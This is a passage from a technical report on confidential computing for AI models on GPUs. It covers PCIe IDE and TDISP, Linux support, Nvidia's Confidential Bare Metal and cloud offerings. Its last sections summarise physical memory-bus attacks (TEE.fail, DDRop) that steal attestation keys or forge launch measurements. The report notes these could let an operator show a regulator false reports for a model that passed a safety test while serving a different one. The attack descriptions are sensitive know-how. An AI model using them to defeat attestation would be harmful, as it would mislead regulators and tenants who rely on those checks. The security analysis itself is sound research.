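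Selective streams can also run out. Each one takes a slot in the device, another in the root port and a third in a pool that several root ports share. The Linux documentation that came with Williams's code says the number of streams may be limited, and Linux shows administrators how many remain. An operator who wants to protect eight GPUs and their network cards needs at least one stream for each device.

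### What IDE is likely to cost

There seem to be no published measurements of IDE on an Nvidia GPU, but the packet format allows a rough estimate of the bandwidth it uses. Each protected packet gains a 4-byte prefix and up to 12 bytes for the tag. On a Gen5 link, a packet with 256 bytes of data already has about 24 bytes of header and framing. IDE therefore raises its size from about 280 bytes to at most 296, an increase of up to 5.7%. One tag can cover up to eight packets, which lowers the increase to about 2%.

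The overhead is proportionally larger for small packets. A packet with only 64 bytes of data grows by 18% if it has its own tag and by 6% if eight packets share one. The estimate leaves out the slight delay that encryption adds to each packet. Even the 18% overhead is small compared with the effect of the bounce buffer, which cuts the copy rate by about 80%.

The estimate assumes that the encryption hardware can process data as fast as the link carries it. On a GPU with slower encryption hardware, inline encryption would lose some of this advantage.

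### How a confidential VM accepts a device

IDE protects data on the PCIe link, but it does not remove the bounce buffer, because the processor still blocks the device from the VM's private memory. TDISP sets out how the VM can lift that block without relying on the hypervisor.

TDISP splits enforcement of its rules between two security managers, one on the host and one on the device. Intel builds the host's security manager into the TDX module, with a helper VM that communicates with the device, while AMD uses firmware on a separate security processor. The device security manager runs inside the GPU or network card. The hypervisor still assigns devices to VMs and carries messages between the two managers, but it cannot read the messages, or change them without being detected.

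A VM accepts a device interface, which can be a whole device or one of the virtual devices into which some hardware can be divided. One VM can have several interfaces, but two VMs cannot share one. In Intel's version, a GPU would join the developer's confidential VM like this:

1. The host's security manager opens an SPDM session with the GPU and collects its certificate and firmware measurements. It keeps a hash of them.
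2. The two security managers set up an IDE stream.
3. The hypervisor configures the interface and has the host's security manager lock it. The GPU notes which IDE stream the lock request named and will accept the VM's protected traffic only on that stream.
4. The hypervisor assigns the interface to the VM and passes on the certificate and measurements. The VM hashes them and asks the TDX module to compare the result with the stored hash, which would expose any change the hypervisor had made.
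5. The VM checks that the certificate leads back to a manufacturer it trusts and that the measurements match the manufacturer's published values.
6. The VM requests a report of the locked configuration from the GPU's security manager. If the report matches what the VM expects, the VM accepts the GPU's register addresses and the mappings that give the GPU access to private memory.
7. The VM asks for the interface to start. The GPU can now read and write the VM's private memory.

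Before accepting the GPU, the VM also confirms with the TDX module that the secure session is with the same device whose certificate the VM has just checked, and that the module generated every key on the stream. Without the first check, the hypervisor could show the VM a genuine GPU's certificate while connecting it to something else.

The hypervisor also delivers the VM's requests, so it might replace one with another. To prevent this, the VM identifies each message to the TDX module before sending it. When the hypervisor submits a message to the module to be encrypted for the GPU, the module checks that it is the one the VM identified.

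### When the configuration changes

Solomon explains that a TDISP device must be able to lock its configuration and report tampering to the VM. Otherwise, the operator could change the GPU's settings after the VM had checked them. The requirement covers the standard PCIe settings and the device's own registers for memory mapping, caching and direct memory access.

If a locked setting changes, the interface goes into an error state and the device stops accepting the VM's protected register accesses, which it accepts only while the interface is running. The interface then has to return to the unlocked state, and the VM has to check it again before using it. An operator can therefore interrupt the developer's work by changing a locked setting.

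The same rule could cause accidental failures. Two of the settings that must stay fixed control whether a device can start its own transfers and whether it responds to memory accesses. Both are in the PCIe command register, which ordinary Linux code sometimes writes to unnecessarily. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), a set of AMD patches from February 2026, includes a proposal to stop these writes.

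While the interface is running, the GPU also rejects the hypervisor's attempts to access protected registers. Each packet has a bit that indicates whether it is trusted, and the GPU rejects packets addressed to these registers if that bit is not set or they arrive on the wrong stream.

The processor caches recent address translations for devices, and when a GPU is removed from a VM, an old entry could let it reach memory that the VM no longer shares with it. On Intel machines, the TDX module has to clear those entries because the VM cannot trust the hypervisor to do it.

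### What direct access changes for the tenant

Direct access to private memory might also reduce the delays that slow language model serving on Blackwell. If the GPU could read its commands from private memory, the driver might not need to encrypt each one and pass it through the bounce buffer. The small copy that returns new tokens might no longer block the serving software. But Nvidia's white paper does not describe how the driver would submit work in this mode, so it is unclear how much of the 12-microsecond delay per submission would remain. The overhead from encrypting NVLink traffic would not change, because TDISP and IDE apply only to PCIe.

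Direct access could also close two of the gaps that researchers found on the H100. If Nvidia rewrote its software, the command queue's address table and the signal that a memory wipe has finished could both move to private memory.

In return, the tenant has to trust the GPU more. With a bounce buffer, the GPU can reach only the pages that the driver has shared, so faulty GPU firmware cannot read the rest of the VM's memory. TDISP may remove this limit. Intel's design lets the processor and the device use the same address tables, so an accepted GPU could in principle reach any private page the VM can.

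A VM that accepts a single interface must also trust the entire device security manager, according to Intel's (2023) guide for device makers. If several tenants shared a network card, a flaw in that card's security firmware could expose all of them.

TDISP gives a regulator less assurance than it gives the developer. The VM receives the device's certificate and measurements, and software in the VM determines whether to accept the device. A careless or dishonest tenant could run software that accepts any device. To rely on the result, the regulator would need an attestation report for the VM itself, showing that it ran software that makes these checks properly.

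### Flaws in the IDE specification

In December 2025, CERT/CC, the vulnerability centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published three flaws in the design of IDE. Its *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) credits four people with reporting them, and SecurityWeek identifies the finders as Intel employees. Because the flaws are in the specification, a manufacturer could follow it correctly and still build a vulnerable product.

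All three could lead a device or processor to accept old or incorrect data:

- **CVE-2025-9612:** a receiving port lacks a check on the order of packets, so an attacker may be able to reorder them and make the receiver process stale data.
- **CVE-2025-9613:** a receiver may not fully clear a read request that has timed out. It can then accept the wrong data if an attacker injects a packet with a matching label.
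- **CVE-2025-9614:** a receiver may not fully clear old packets when a stream stops or changes its keys, and may process them afterwards.

The second flaw depends on how PCIe handles reads. Each read request has a short label, and the response carries the same label so that the device can match the two. If the response takes too long, the device gives up and can reuse the label for another request. An attacker without the key cannot forge an encrypted response, but could presumably hold back a genuine one and release it when the label is in use again.

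These attacks threaten the integrity of the computation, which matters most to an outside verifier, but none of them reveals a model's weights directly. A GPU that processed an old block of data in place of a new one could give a wrong answer while its attestation report remained valid. CERT/CC warns that operating systems and applications may not detect the substitution, because IDE works below them.

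AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* gives CVE-2025-9612 a severity of 1.8 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs local access and high privileges. An operator has both. According to Solomon, IDE was designed to protect against people with bus analysers and modified switches, the same people who could exploit these flaws. The risk to a tenant is therefore higher than the score indicates, although the attacks still look difficult because the attacker has to produce particular patterns of traffic at the right moment.

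PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe specification, has drafted a change that will appear in revisions 6.5 and 7.1. Manufacturers can also apply it to revision 5 systems. CERT/CC advises manufacturers to correct their products and use updated compliance tests, and users to install the resulting firmware.

AMD and Intel reported that all three flaws affected them. Nvidia reported that none affected it, but published no explanation. Its hardware may handle packet order more strictly than the specification required, or its GPUs may not yet have been using IDE. When published, the notice listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as "unknown". A tenant who later uses inline encryption will need to check that the attestation reports show corrected firmware at both ends of the link.

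### Which revisions and hardware support it

PCIe revision numbers can be misleading because each revision defines both a new top speed and a set of optional features. According to Solomon, PCI-SIG released IDE as an optional extension in late 2021. IDE then became part of revision 6.0. TDISP was a newer extension when Solomon wrote in January 2023. It is now in chapter 11 of the specification and, according to Williams, has been there since revision 6.1.

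Neither IDE nor TDISP requires a link to run at Gen6 speed. CERT/CC's advice for revision 5 systems shows that manufacturers also build IDE into Gen5 hardware. IDE is optional, so a Gen6 link may lack it. A buyer has to check for both IDE and TDISP by name.

Every part of the path between the processor and the GPU must support the standards. Nertney and Mandakolathur list a compatible processor, a Blackwell GPU, suitable firmware and drivers, and any switch in between. They do not offer the feature on Hopper. AMD calls its version SEV-TIO, and Intel calls its version TDX Connect. Kardashevskiy wrote an earlier set of his patches for AMD's Turin server processors. Engineers working on Arm and RISC-V processors are also helping to develop the shared Linux code.

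### What Linux has merged

Linux developers are adding these standards in stages. As Williams (2025), in *PCI/TSM*, explains, the aim is for each stage to be small enough to review and useful by itself. Kardashevskiy lists four:

1. The host sets up IDE.
2. A VM can lock and accept a device, and read its interface report.
3. The host sets up direct access to private memory and protected access to the device's registers.
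4. Linux handles the device's certificates and measurements.

The first stage arrived in Linux 6.19, released on 8 February 2026. It supports only AMD's SEV-TIO, although AMD, Intel and Arm developers had all built versions on the same shared code. The release also contains an outline of the functions TDISP will need.

In the first stage, IDE hides traffic from somebody with a probe on the link, but the device still delivers it to shared memory, which the host can read. Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026) therefore overstates what this stage does when it describes the new feature as stopping the host's operating system from snooping on traffic between a confidential VM and a device. A GPU in CC mode would still need its own software encryption, and IDE would encrypt the ciphertext a second time. This might protect some details that CC mode leaves exposed on the wire, but it would not make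 copying faster.

AMD's patches for the second stage followed on 25 February 2026. With them, an administrator inside the VM writes to one file to lock a device and to another to accept it, then loads the driver. Linux normally forces every device in a confidential VM to use a bounce buffer, and one of the patches removes this requirement for accepted devices. Kardashevskiy reports that direct access to encrypted memory "should work right away", and mentions test devices but does not say whether any was a GPU. The matching host code was in AMD's own development version of Linux.

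The order of the stages leaves a security gap, because a VM could accept a device in the second stage but Linux would not handle the evidence about it until the fourth. Until then, a tenant would need separate software to check the device's certificate and measurements. Nvidia already supplies attestation software for its GPUs, but makers of other devices may not.

Intel's patches are further behind. Xu (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, posted 31 of them in late March 2026, covering only the first stage. Xu hoped to get them into Linux 7.1 but called that target "quite aggressive", and they missed it. The patches depend on tdx_host, a software device that represents the TDX module within Linux. Gao (2026), in *coco/tdx-host*, shows that the developers of Linux's TDX code accepted that device only on 3 June. Linux normally takes no new features for a release after its first test version, which for 7.1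 came out in April.

The tdx_host device was then ready for Linux 7.2, mainly to let operators update the TDX module without restarting the machine. *x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*, the request to include that release's TDX changes, describes this as the biggest one. It helps tenants because operators can fix security flaws sooner, but it does not encrypt any links. Xu planned to submit the IDE patches through a separate route, so 7.2 may include them even though this request does not.

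The best evidence on the second stage is the history of the file that contains the shared PCIe code. *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* shows no changes after November 2025, when the file had only placeholders for the functions a VM would use to accept a device. Standard Linux therefore probably still lacked these functions in summer 2026, though later releases may have added them.

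| Part | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|
| IDE on AMD processors | Included in Linux 6.19, February 2026 |
| IDE on Intel processors | Patches posted in March 2026; too late for Linux 7.1 |
| Accepting a device from inside a VM | AMD patches posted in February 2026; apparently not in Linux 7.2-rc5 |
| Host support for direct memory access | In AMD's development version |
| Device certificates and measurements | Planned as the fourth stage |
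| Inline encryption on an Nvidia GPU | Described as a future option in August 2025 |

### Whether it works with a GPU yet

Nvidia's paper is inconsistent about the last row. Nertney and Mandakolathur first present TDISP and IDE, when describing the GPU modes, as an alternative to the bounce buffer for anyone with compatible hardware and software. Near the end, they say inline encryption can be used "in the future" with the B100 and B200. The second description fits the rest of the evidence better, because Linux did not yet have even the first stage.

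Cloud providers often use modified kernels, so they are not limited to what standard Linux supports. Nvidia has supported confidential computing on such kernels before. For Hopper GPUs on Intel machines, Nvidia's *580trd1 trusted computing solutions release notes* call for a vendor's modified version of Linux 6.12. A provider could adopt AMD's development code and offer direct access before standard Linux supports it.

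But there is little sign that anyone has done so with an Nvidia GPU. The Blackwell measurements from 2026 show the low copy speeds of software encryption, and Asad and Grunseid were still waiting for GPUs and network cards to support TDISP. As of December 2026, a tenant should assume that a confidential GPU uses a bounce buffer unless the provider can show otherwise. In a simple copy test on a Gen5 link, a rate near 50 GB per second would suggest that encryption is inline or that CC mode is off, which the tenant could check with an attestation report. A rate around 10 GB per second would indicate that the processor is still encrypting the data itself.

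## Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal and what clouds offer

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia announced Confidential Bare Metal. It lets a developer of frontier models run all the software on a whole server in another company's data centre, while the server's owner cannot read the model or the data. Nvidia aims it at the tenants with the most to lose, so it is a fair test of how mature confidential computing on GPUs has become. Large clouds already rent out single confidential GPUs, but the evidence for anything bigger is mostly previews and announcements.

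### Three modes

Nvidia now offers three modes, which differ mainly in how much of the machine the tenant runs. With a confidential virtual machine (VM), the operator runs the host and the hypervisor, and the tenant supplies the VM's image. With confidential containers, the tenant supplies only an application packaged with the libraries it needs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many servers, starts them in groups called pods, each in its own small confidential VM.

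Containers are less work for the tenant but add a weak point. Kubernetes determines what each pod runs, and the operator often controls Kubernetes, so the operator could make a pod start a different program. NVIDIA therefore makes the protection conditional on keeping Kubernetes' control software separate and enforcing a policy on what the pod may do.

Confidential Bare Metal also gives the tenant control of the host. "Bare metal" usually means a rented server without the operator's hypervisor, so the tenant's operating system runs directly on the hardware. The term can mislead because NVIDIA also says its container design runs on bare-metal infrastructure, meaning the operator's servers. In that design, the tenant's containers still run inside virtual machines.

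Lambda, a cloud company that rents bare-metal servers, says frontier labs choose them for predictable performance and direct control of firmware. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for cloud operators, says bare metal isolates tenants best but costs the most, partly because the operator has to clean each server between tenants. NVIDIA expects virtual machines to suit most customers.

### What keeps the operator out

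Nvidia has published little about how the isolation works. Its documentation places the infrastructure owner "outside the runtime trust boundary". A Chinese news report, Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), adds that the product combines hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control to protect data in memory and during execution. Neither source names the hardware feature that provides the isolation. Unlike a confidential VM, a bare-metal server has no operator-run hypervisor that must be blocked, but the operator still has other ways to gain access.

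One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off and update its firmware, even when the main operating system is not running. Another is the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system, which sits between the server and the network. The operator could also have altered the server's firmware before the tenant arrived, or could attach a probe to its wiring.

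*Workload Isolation* recommends measured boot and attestation for every processor in the data centre that runs an operating system, including BMCs and DPUs. The tenant could check the whole server if the operator passed on the attestation reports. But another NVIDIA guide describes a "zero trust" bare-metal design in which the DPU treats the tenant's server as untrusted and gives it no access to the DPU's management functions. This protects the operator's network from the tenant. The tenant then has to rely on the operator for evidence about the DPU and should encrypt everything that leaves the server.

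Server processors from Intel and AMD can also encrypt all of their memory with a key made at start-up, without a virtual machine. That would protect against someone who removed the memory chips. Nvidia doesn't say on its product pages whether Confidential Bare Metal uses this encryption. A developer considering the product should ask which parts of the server appear in the attestation report, because that determines how much of the operator's access the tenant can check.

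The new mode might also run faster than a confidential VM. On bare metal, the tenant's own operating system controls what the GPU can access, so the GPU could in principle fetch data without a bounce buffer. Someone with a probe could then read that data on the PCIe link unless the link hardware encrypted it. Nvidia does not explain on its product pages which route the data takes or give a performance figure for this mode.

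### Who still has to trust the developer

According to Nvidia's documentation, the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted" in this mode. That suits the developer in the earlier example, who wants protection from the cloud provider, but it doesn't protect the developer's customers or the regulator from the developer. One of the developer's administrators could log in after start-up and replace the tested model, unless the server had been started from a locked image that allows no logins. The regulator would need attestation of that image.

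Cohere, a Canadian AI company, promises users of its Model Vault service that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see their data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* makes the same promise for the technology in general. Confidential Bare Metal by itself hides the data only from the cloud provider. According to Sina, Cohere plans to build it into Model Vault. If Cohere's staff run the host, they will be inside the trusted boundary, and whether they can see users' data will depend on what the software lets them do.

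Cohere also plans to open-source the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it does not log, export or leak data. This would address the problem, provided that customers can use attestation to verify that the server is running the published software.

### Supported systems and named adopters

Sina lists three additions to the supported hardware. Grace Blackwell NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processors. HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8 each combine eight GPUs from Rubin, the next generation, with conventional x86 processors. HGX is a platform that other manufacturers build into their servers, while DGX is Nvidia's complete server.

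The report gives this list for Nvidia's confidential computing as a whole, so some of the systems may not support all three modes. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential containers, lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 with Intel and AMD processors. It doesn't list the NVL72 rack or the Grace processor, so bare metal may be the only mode on Grace Blackwell racks for now.

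The container mode still seems young. According to the same page, it requires a patched version of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines, and Ubuntu 25.10, an interim Linux release supported for only nine months. All the GPUs on a host must go to one confidential VM, although Yin and Wang showed that a B300 server could be divided between two tenants. Red Hat, whose software many companies use to run Kubernetes, still classes its version of the GPU feature as a "Technology Preview".

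Sina names several clouds, but mostly without saying what each one offers:

| Company | Offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Confidential VM with one H100 | Generally available |
| Google Cloud | Confidential VM with one H100 | Available to rent |
| Google Cloud | G4, with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | Preview |
| Google Cloud | A4X Max, with GB300 NVL72 racks | Support announced in October 2026, no date given |
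| Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale | Nvidia confidential computing, mode not specified | Support reported in October 2026 |
| Cohere | Confidential Bare Metal in Model Vault | Planned |

Chrapek and colleagues and Wang, Waqas and Smith tested the services in the first two rows. The G4 preview dates from Google's annual conference in spring 2026. By July it covered every Google Cloud region, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026), a short news summary.

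Google also rents out G4 machines with as little as an eighth of a GPU, but a confidential tenant may have to rent at least a whole one. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a server with eight of the same GPUs, in a configuration that does not support splitting them.

When Google launched the preview, NVIDIA called it the first confidential Blackwell service in the cloud. Corvex, a smaller cloud provider, may have been earlier. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) reports that Corvex had deployed B200 servers with encrypted traffic between GPUs by early March. Both claims can be true if Corvex had tested the system but was not yet selling it.

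Some buyers will not need a cloud. NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell to protect a model's weights on servers at customers' own sites. Google offers its Gemini models in preview under the same kind of arrangement.

### What Nvidia claims for Rubin

Nvidia makes its boldest claims about Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The product page describes the whole rack, including the connections between chips, as one security domain. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing across a rack, with encryption on every bus. Blackwell's encrypted groups are limited to eight GPUs, while Vera Rubin's would include all 72.

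If Rubin is the first to protect a whole rack, the older Grace Blackwell rack may protect each server without encrypting all the NVLink traffic between them. A tenant who rents all 72 GPUs would share that network with no other tenants, as with Protected PCIe on Hopper, but the operator could still tap the links. Sina's report does not settle whether the older rack encrypts all of this traffic. It lists the eight-GPU Rubin systems as newly supported but not Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia may already have counted as supported.

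Nvidia promises "near-native performance" for the rack but gives no percentage. The product page's figure of up to 98% comes from the Blackwell tests described earlier, which are a poor guide to Rubin's performance. In Vera Rubin, the processor and GPU communicate over NVLink-C2C, a direct connection between chips, instead of PCIe. This could shorten the delays that slowed serving on Blackwell, or, because the GPU is faster, the delays could take up a larger share of the total time. Finding out would require running the same workload with confidential computing on and off, preferably using a model spread across the whole rack.

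Manufacturers and clouds are already preparing to sell Vera Rubin hardware. HPE (2026) added it to its range in March. Google has announced A5X, a bare-metal service built from Vera Rubin racks, with up to 80,000 GPUs at one site. Nvidia does not mention a confidential mode in its account of A5X.

### Accelerators from other companies

Large AI developers also use chips from makers other than Nvidia. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 writes that the security of a model's weights depends on the least secure chip and data centre that hold a copy. A developer who runs the same model on Nvidia GPUs and on another company's chips therefore gains little from protecting only the Nvidia GPUs.

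| Accelerator | State of confidential computing | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | On sale, with attestation by the GPU | December 2026 |
| AMD Instinct | No equivalent of CC mode on general sale | 2025 |
| Google TPU | Used inside Google's own private AI service | November 2025 |
| AWS Trainium | AWS staff have no login to customers' machines; encrypted path to the chip planned | April 2024 |
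| Huawei Ascend | Research prototype | 2024 |
| Graphcore IPU | Experimental support in a finished chip | 2023 |

Any of these companies may have changed what it offers, so the older rows are a starting point for a buyer's questions. AMD has much of what it needs, because its server processors already support confidential VMs and the standards for admitting a device to one. It lacked a GPU that could block the host from accessing its memory and attest to having done so.

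Google and Amazon each design their own accelerators and run the clouds that rent them out. Amazon relies on Nitro, its own system of security chips and a minimal hypervisor, which gives staff no way to log in. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini on TPUs in protected environments for Google's own products. Either design can stop a curious employee, but a customer who distrusts the company as a whole would be checking a report signed with keys from that company. With an Nvidia GPU in Google's cloud, the chip maker and the operator are at least separate firms.

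Before Nvidia's design was generally available, engineers from Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chip company that SoftBank bought in 2024, developed a promising alternative. They put encryption hardware on the accelerator itself, fast enough to keep up with the PCIe link, and their software did not need a trusted environment on the CPU. They reported less than 5% overhead in training tests on a development board. Huawei's researchers also designed their Ascend prototype so that the tenant would not have to trust the host. Leaving the CPU out would mean trusting fewer companies, but neither project shows that customers could buy such a system.

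### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has had a related system in everyday use since 2024. Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple built it on servers with its own chips. It is notable for letting outsiders inspect the software behind the attestation:

1. Apple publishes the software image for each production release and records its measurement in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
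2. The phone obtains attestation from the servers and checks that their measurements appear in the log.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
4. The server deletes the user's data after it has replied.

Apple also provides tools for running the published images on a Mac and has released the source code of some security components, so researchers can look for flaws in the software that a measurement identifies. For much of that software they have only compiled code, and they still have to trust Apple's chips and keys. But the log makes it hard for Apple to send one user to a secretly modified server, because the phone would reject any software that the log did not list.

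Nvidia has announced that Apple's Private Cloud Compute will expand beyond Apple's own hardware to Nvidia GPUs on Google Cloud. Apple will then be a tenant on Google's machines, and its users' privacy will also depend on Nvidia's closed GPU firmware, which outsiders could not inspect even if Apple published all of its own software.

### What a buyer can get in December 2026

Buyers who need only one GPU have the safest options. Azure and Google rent confidential H100 machines, and independent researchers have measured them. Nvidia declared its single-GPU mode on the B200 ready for general use in August 2025. Google's RTX PRO 6000 service is newer and still in preview, so a company with strict uptime requirements should probably wait.

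The hardware and software for a confidential server with eight GPUs exist, but the choice of provider is limited. Eight Hopper GPUs can share a confidential VM if the tenant accepts unencrypted NVLink. Eight Blackwell GPUs can encrypt that traffic, which reduces performance as described earlier, and the container software supports using several B200s together. A buyer can own such a server or ask a specialist cloud such as Corvex for one. Sina's list of clouds does not show which ones rent out eight confidential GPUs as a standard product.

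Confidential computing across a whole rack is possible in principle, since Nvidia has extended support to Grace Blackwell NVL72. Google seems the most likely cloud provider to offer it. Before paying for a rack, a developer should get written answers about the general availability date, NVLink encryption between servers and attestation of the management hardware. Nvidia promises more for Vera Rubin NVL72, but buyers would be relying on the company's description until measurements of the complete rack are published.

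A developer that uses several racks has to build part of the protection itself. The largest security domain that Nvidia describes has 72 GPUs, so Google's planned site with 80,000 GPUs would contain more than 1,100 such domains. Traffic between racks crosses the operator's network, and CC mode on Hopper and Blackwell blocks the direct path from GPU memory to a network card. A tenant that controls its own hosts can encrypt this traffic in software, but this makes communication somewhat slower. The slowdown may be acceptable for a service that runs a separate copy of the model in each rack, but it would probably be much greater when training one model across all the racks.

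## Physical attacks on the hardware that attestation relies on

In October 2025, a team mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attack it named TEE.fail could forge Intel attestation reports using less than $1,000 of equipment and access to a server's memory slots. The team also used forged reports to pass Nvidia's attestation checks while running work without protection. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against such attacks. That position is reasonable for a tenant who trusts the cloud provider to guard its buildings, but not for anyone who needs protection from the provider itself.

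### Attacks through the memory slots

All the attacks in this group use an interposer, here a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its motherboard slot. A passive interposer records the signals passing through it, while an active one also interferes with them.

| Attack | Servers affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, autumn 2025, passive | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Basic tools and parts bought online | An attestation key for Intel's SGX |
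| Battering RAM, autumn 2025, active | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025, passive | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key for SGX and TDX; an application's signing key on AMD |
| DDRop, September 2026, active | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | A forged TDX measurement; another VM's memory |

TEE.fail and WireTap came from the same team, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven in Belgium. The two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, needed DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in newer servers, which their owners could have hoped was too fast for cheap equipment. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

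The low price matters because companies that rely on TEEs had often dismissed physical attacks as laboratory work. A 2020 study had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the attack as taking three minutes.

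### How one stolen key forges any report

TEE.fail exploits the fact, noted earlier, that Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory bus can't decrypt a value but can recognise it when it appears again. When a program signs a message, the secret key determines which of a small set of prepared values the program reads from memory. An observer who recognises those values can therefore work out the key, and Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature to do so.

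The researchers extracted the server's provisioning certification key from a small Intel program that runs inside SGX. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports for both SGX and TDX. With a copy of it, the researchers could create their own signing keys and forge reports with any contents. The server had all of Intel's updates and the status "UpToDate", so a customer checking it would have found nothing wrong.

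A stolen attestation key works on any computer, even an unprotected one, so an attacker who compromises a single server can forge reports for many others.

The results were slightly better for AMD. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an encryption library inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors, but they don't report stealing an AMD attestation key. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't protect against a probe on the memory bus.

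Even if attestation keys were perfectly protected, attackers could still take other secrets directly from a protected program. The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts private and whose currency was worth $57 million. They extracted a key from the protected program on one machine and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, without forging a report. A developer's decryption key for its model weights could be exposed in the same way if the program handling it leaves recognisable patterns in memory.

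### Why the GPU's report is no longer enough

A GPU in CC mode agrees its session keys with the driver in whichever virtual machine it is attached to, but it cannot check whether the processor protects that machine from the operator. Only the processor's report establishes that, which is why *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in confidential VMs, calls the processor the "attestation trust anchor".

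Suppose the operator attaches a real H100 to an ordinary virtual machine and supplies a forged report that the virtual machine is confidential. The forged report and the GPU's genuine one both pass the developer's checks, so the developer's key service releases the key to the weights. The GPU's firewall works as Nvidia designed it, and the GPU encrypts everything it sends over PCIe, but the operator can read both the session keys and the key to the weights in the virtual machine's memory.

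Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This worked because a nonce shows that a report is recent, but not which computer the GPU is plugged into. They tried it on two applications that used dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX. One hosts programming notebooks and the other provides a chat page for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

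The researchers did not need to break the GPU or steal Nvidia's keys, so nothing on Nvidia's side would have looked wrong. TDISP alone would not fix this, because an outsider would still depend on the processor's report, which the attacker has forged.

For the regulator in the earlier example, the danger is that an operator working with the developer could present false attestation reports for the model that passed the safety test while serving a different model.

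### The vendors' answer, and where it fails

Intel and AMD both published replies on 28 October 2025. Intel said that the research does not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. As described earlier, Nvidia also treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

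For many tenants this is a fair position. A company that rents a server from a large cloud is mostly worried about hackers, other tenants and administrators who log in remotely, and none of them can reach the memory slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. A provider can also give access to the server room and control of the servers' software to different people, so that one dishonest employee could not carry out the attack alone.

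Physical security has to prevent even brief access to the server. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack needs one short visit and that everything afterwards happens in software. It lists three ways to get that visit: a dishonest technician, tampering while the server is in transit, and a government that compels access. Tampering in transit weakens the vendors' argument because the interposer is in place before the server reaches the data centre's guards.

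The argument fails when the operator is the adversary. Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security, but many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. One example is BuilderNet, which is part of the Ethereum blockchain system and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

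The same problem arises when a regulator checks an AI developer that runs models in its own data centre, because the developer controls physical access to the hardware. Intel and AMD make no promise of security in this case, so the regulator can't assume that an attestation report is safe from tampering by the developer, even if the firmware is up to date.

### DDRop and the software attacks of 2026

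DDRop drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads the old contents as if they were new. The old data still decrypts correctly because the memory encryption on these servers lacks *freshness*, the assurance that memory holds the latest value written to it. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call it the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an alert customer could notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

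De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked Intel TDX in two ways. They switched another tenant's VM into debug mode, which let the hypervisor read its memory unencrypted, then restored the original settings so the VM kept running with a clean attestation status. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They also started a VM of their own and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. When the VM requested an attestation report, the processor signed the false measurement.

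TDX's optional, stronger integrity mode would prevent the debug attack but not the forged measurement, which is the more serious result for an outside verifier. An attacker using TEE.fail signs reports with a stolen key, so anyone who discovers the theft can stop accepting that key. With DDRop, a genuine, fully updated processor signs a false statement with its own key, and nothing in the signature shows that the statement is false.

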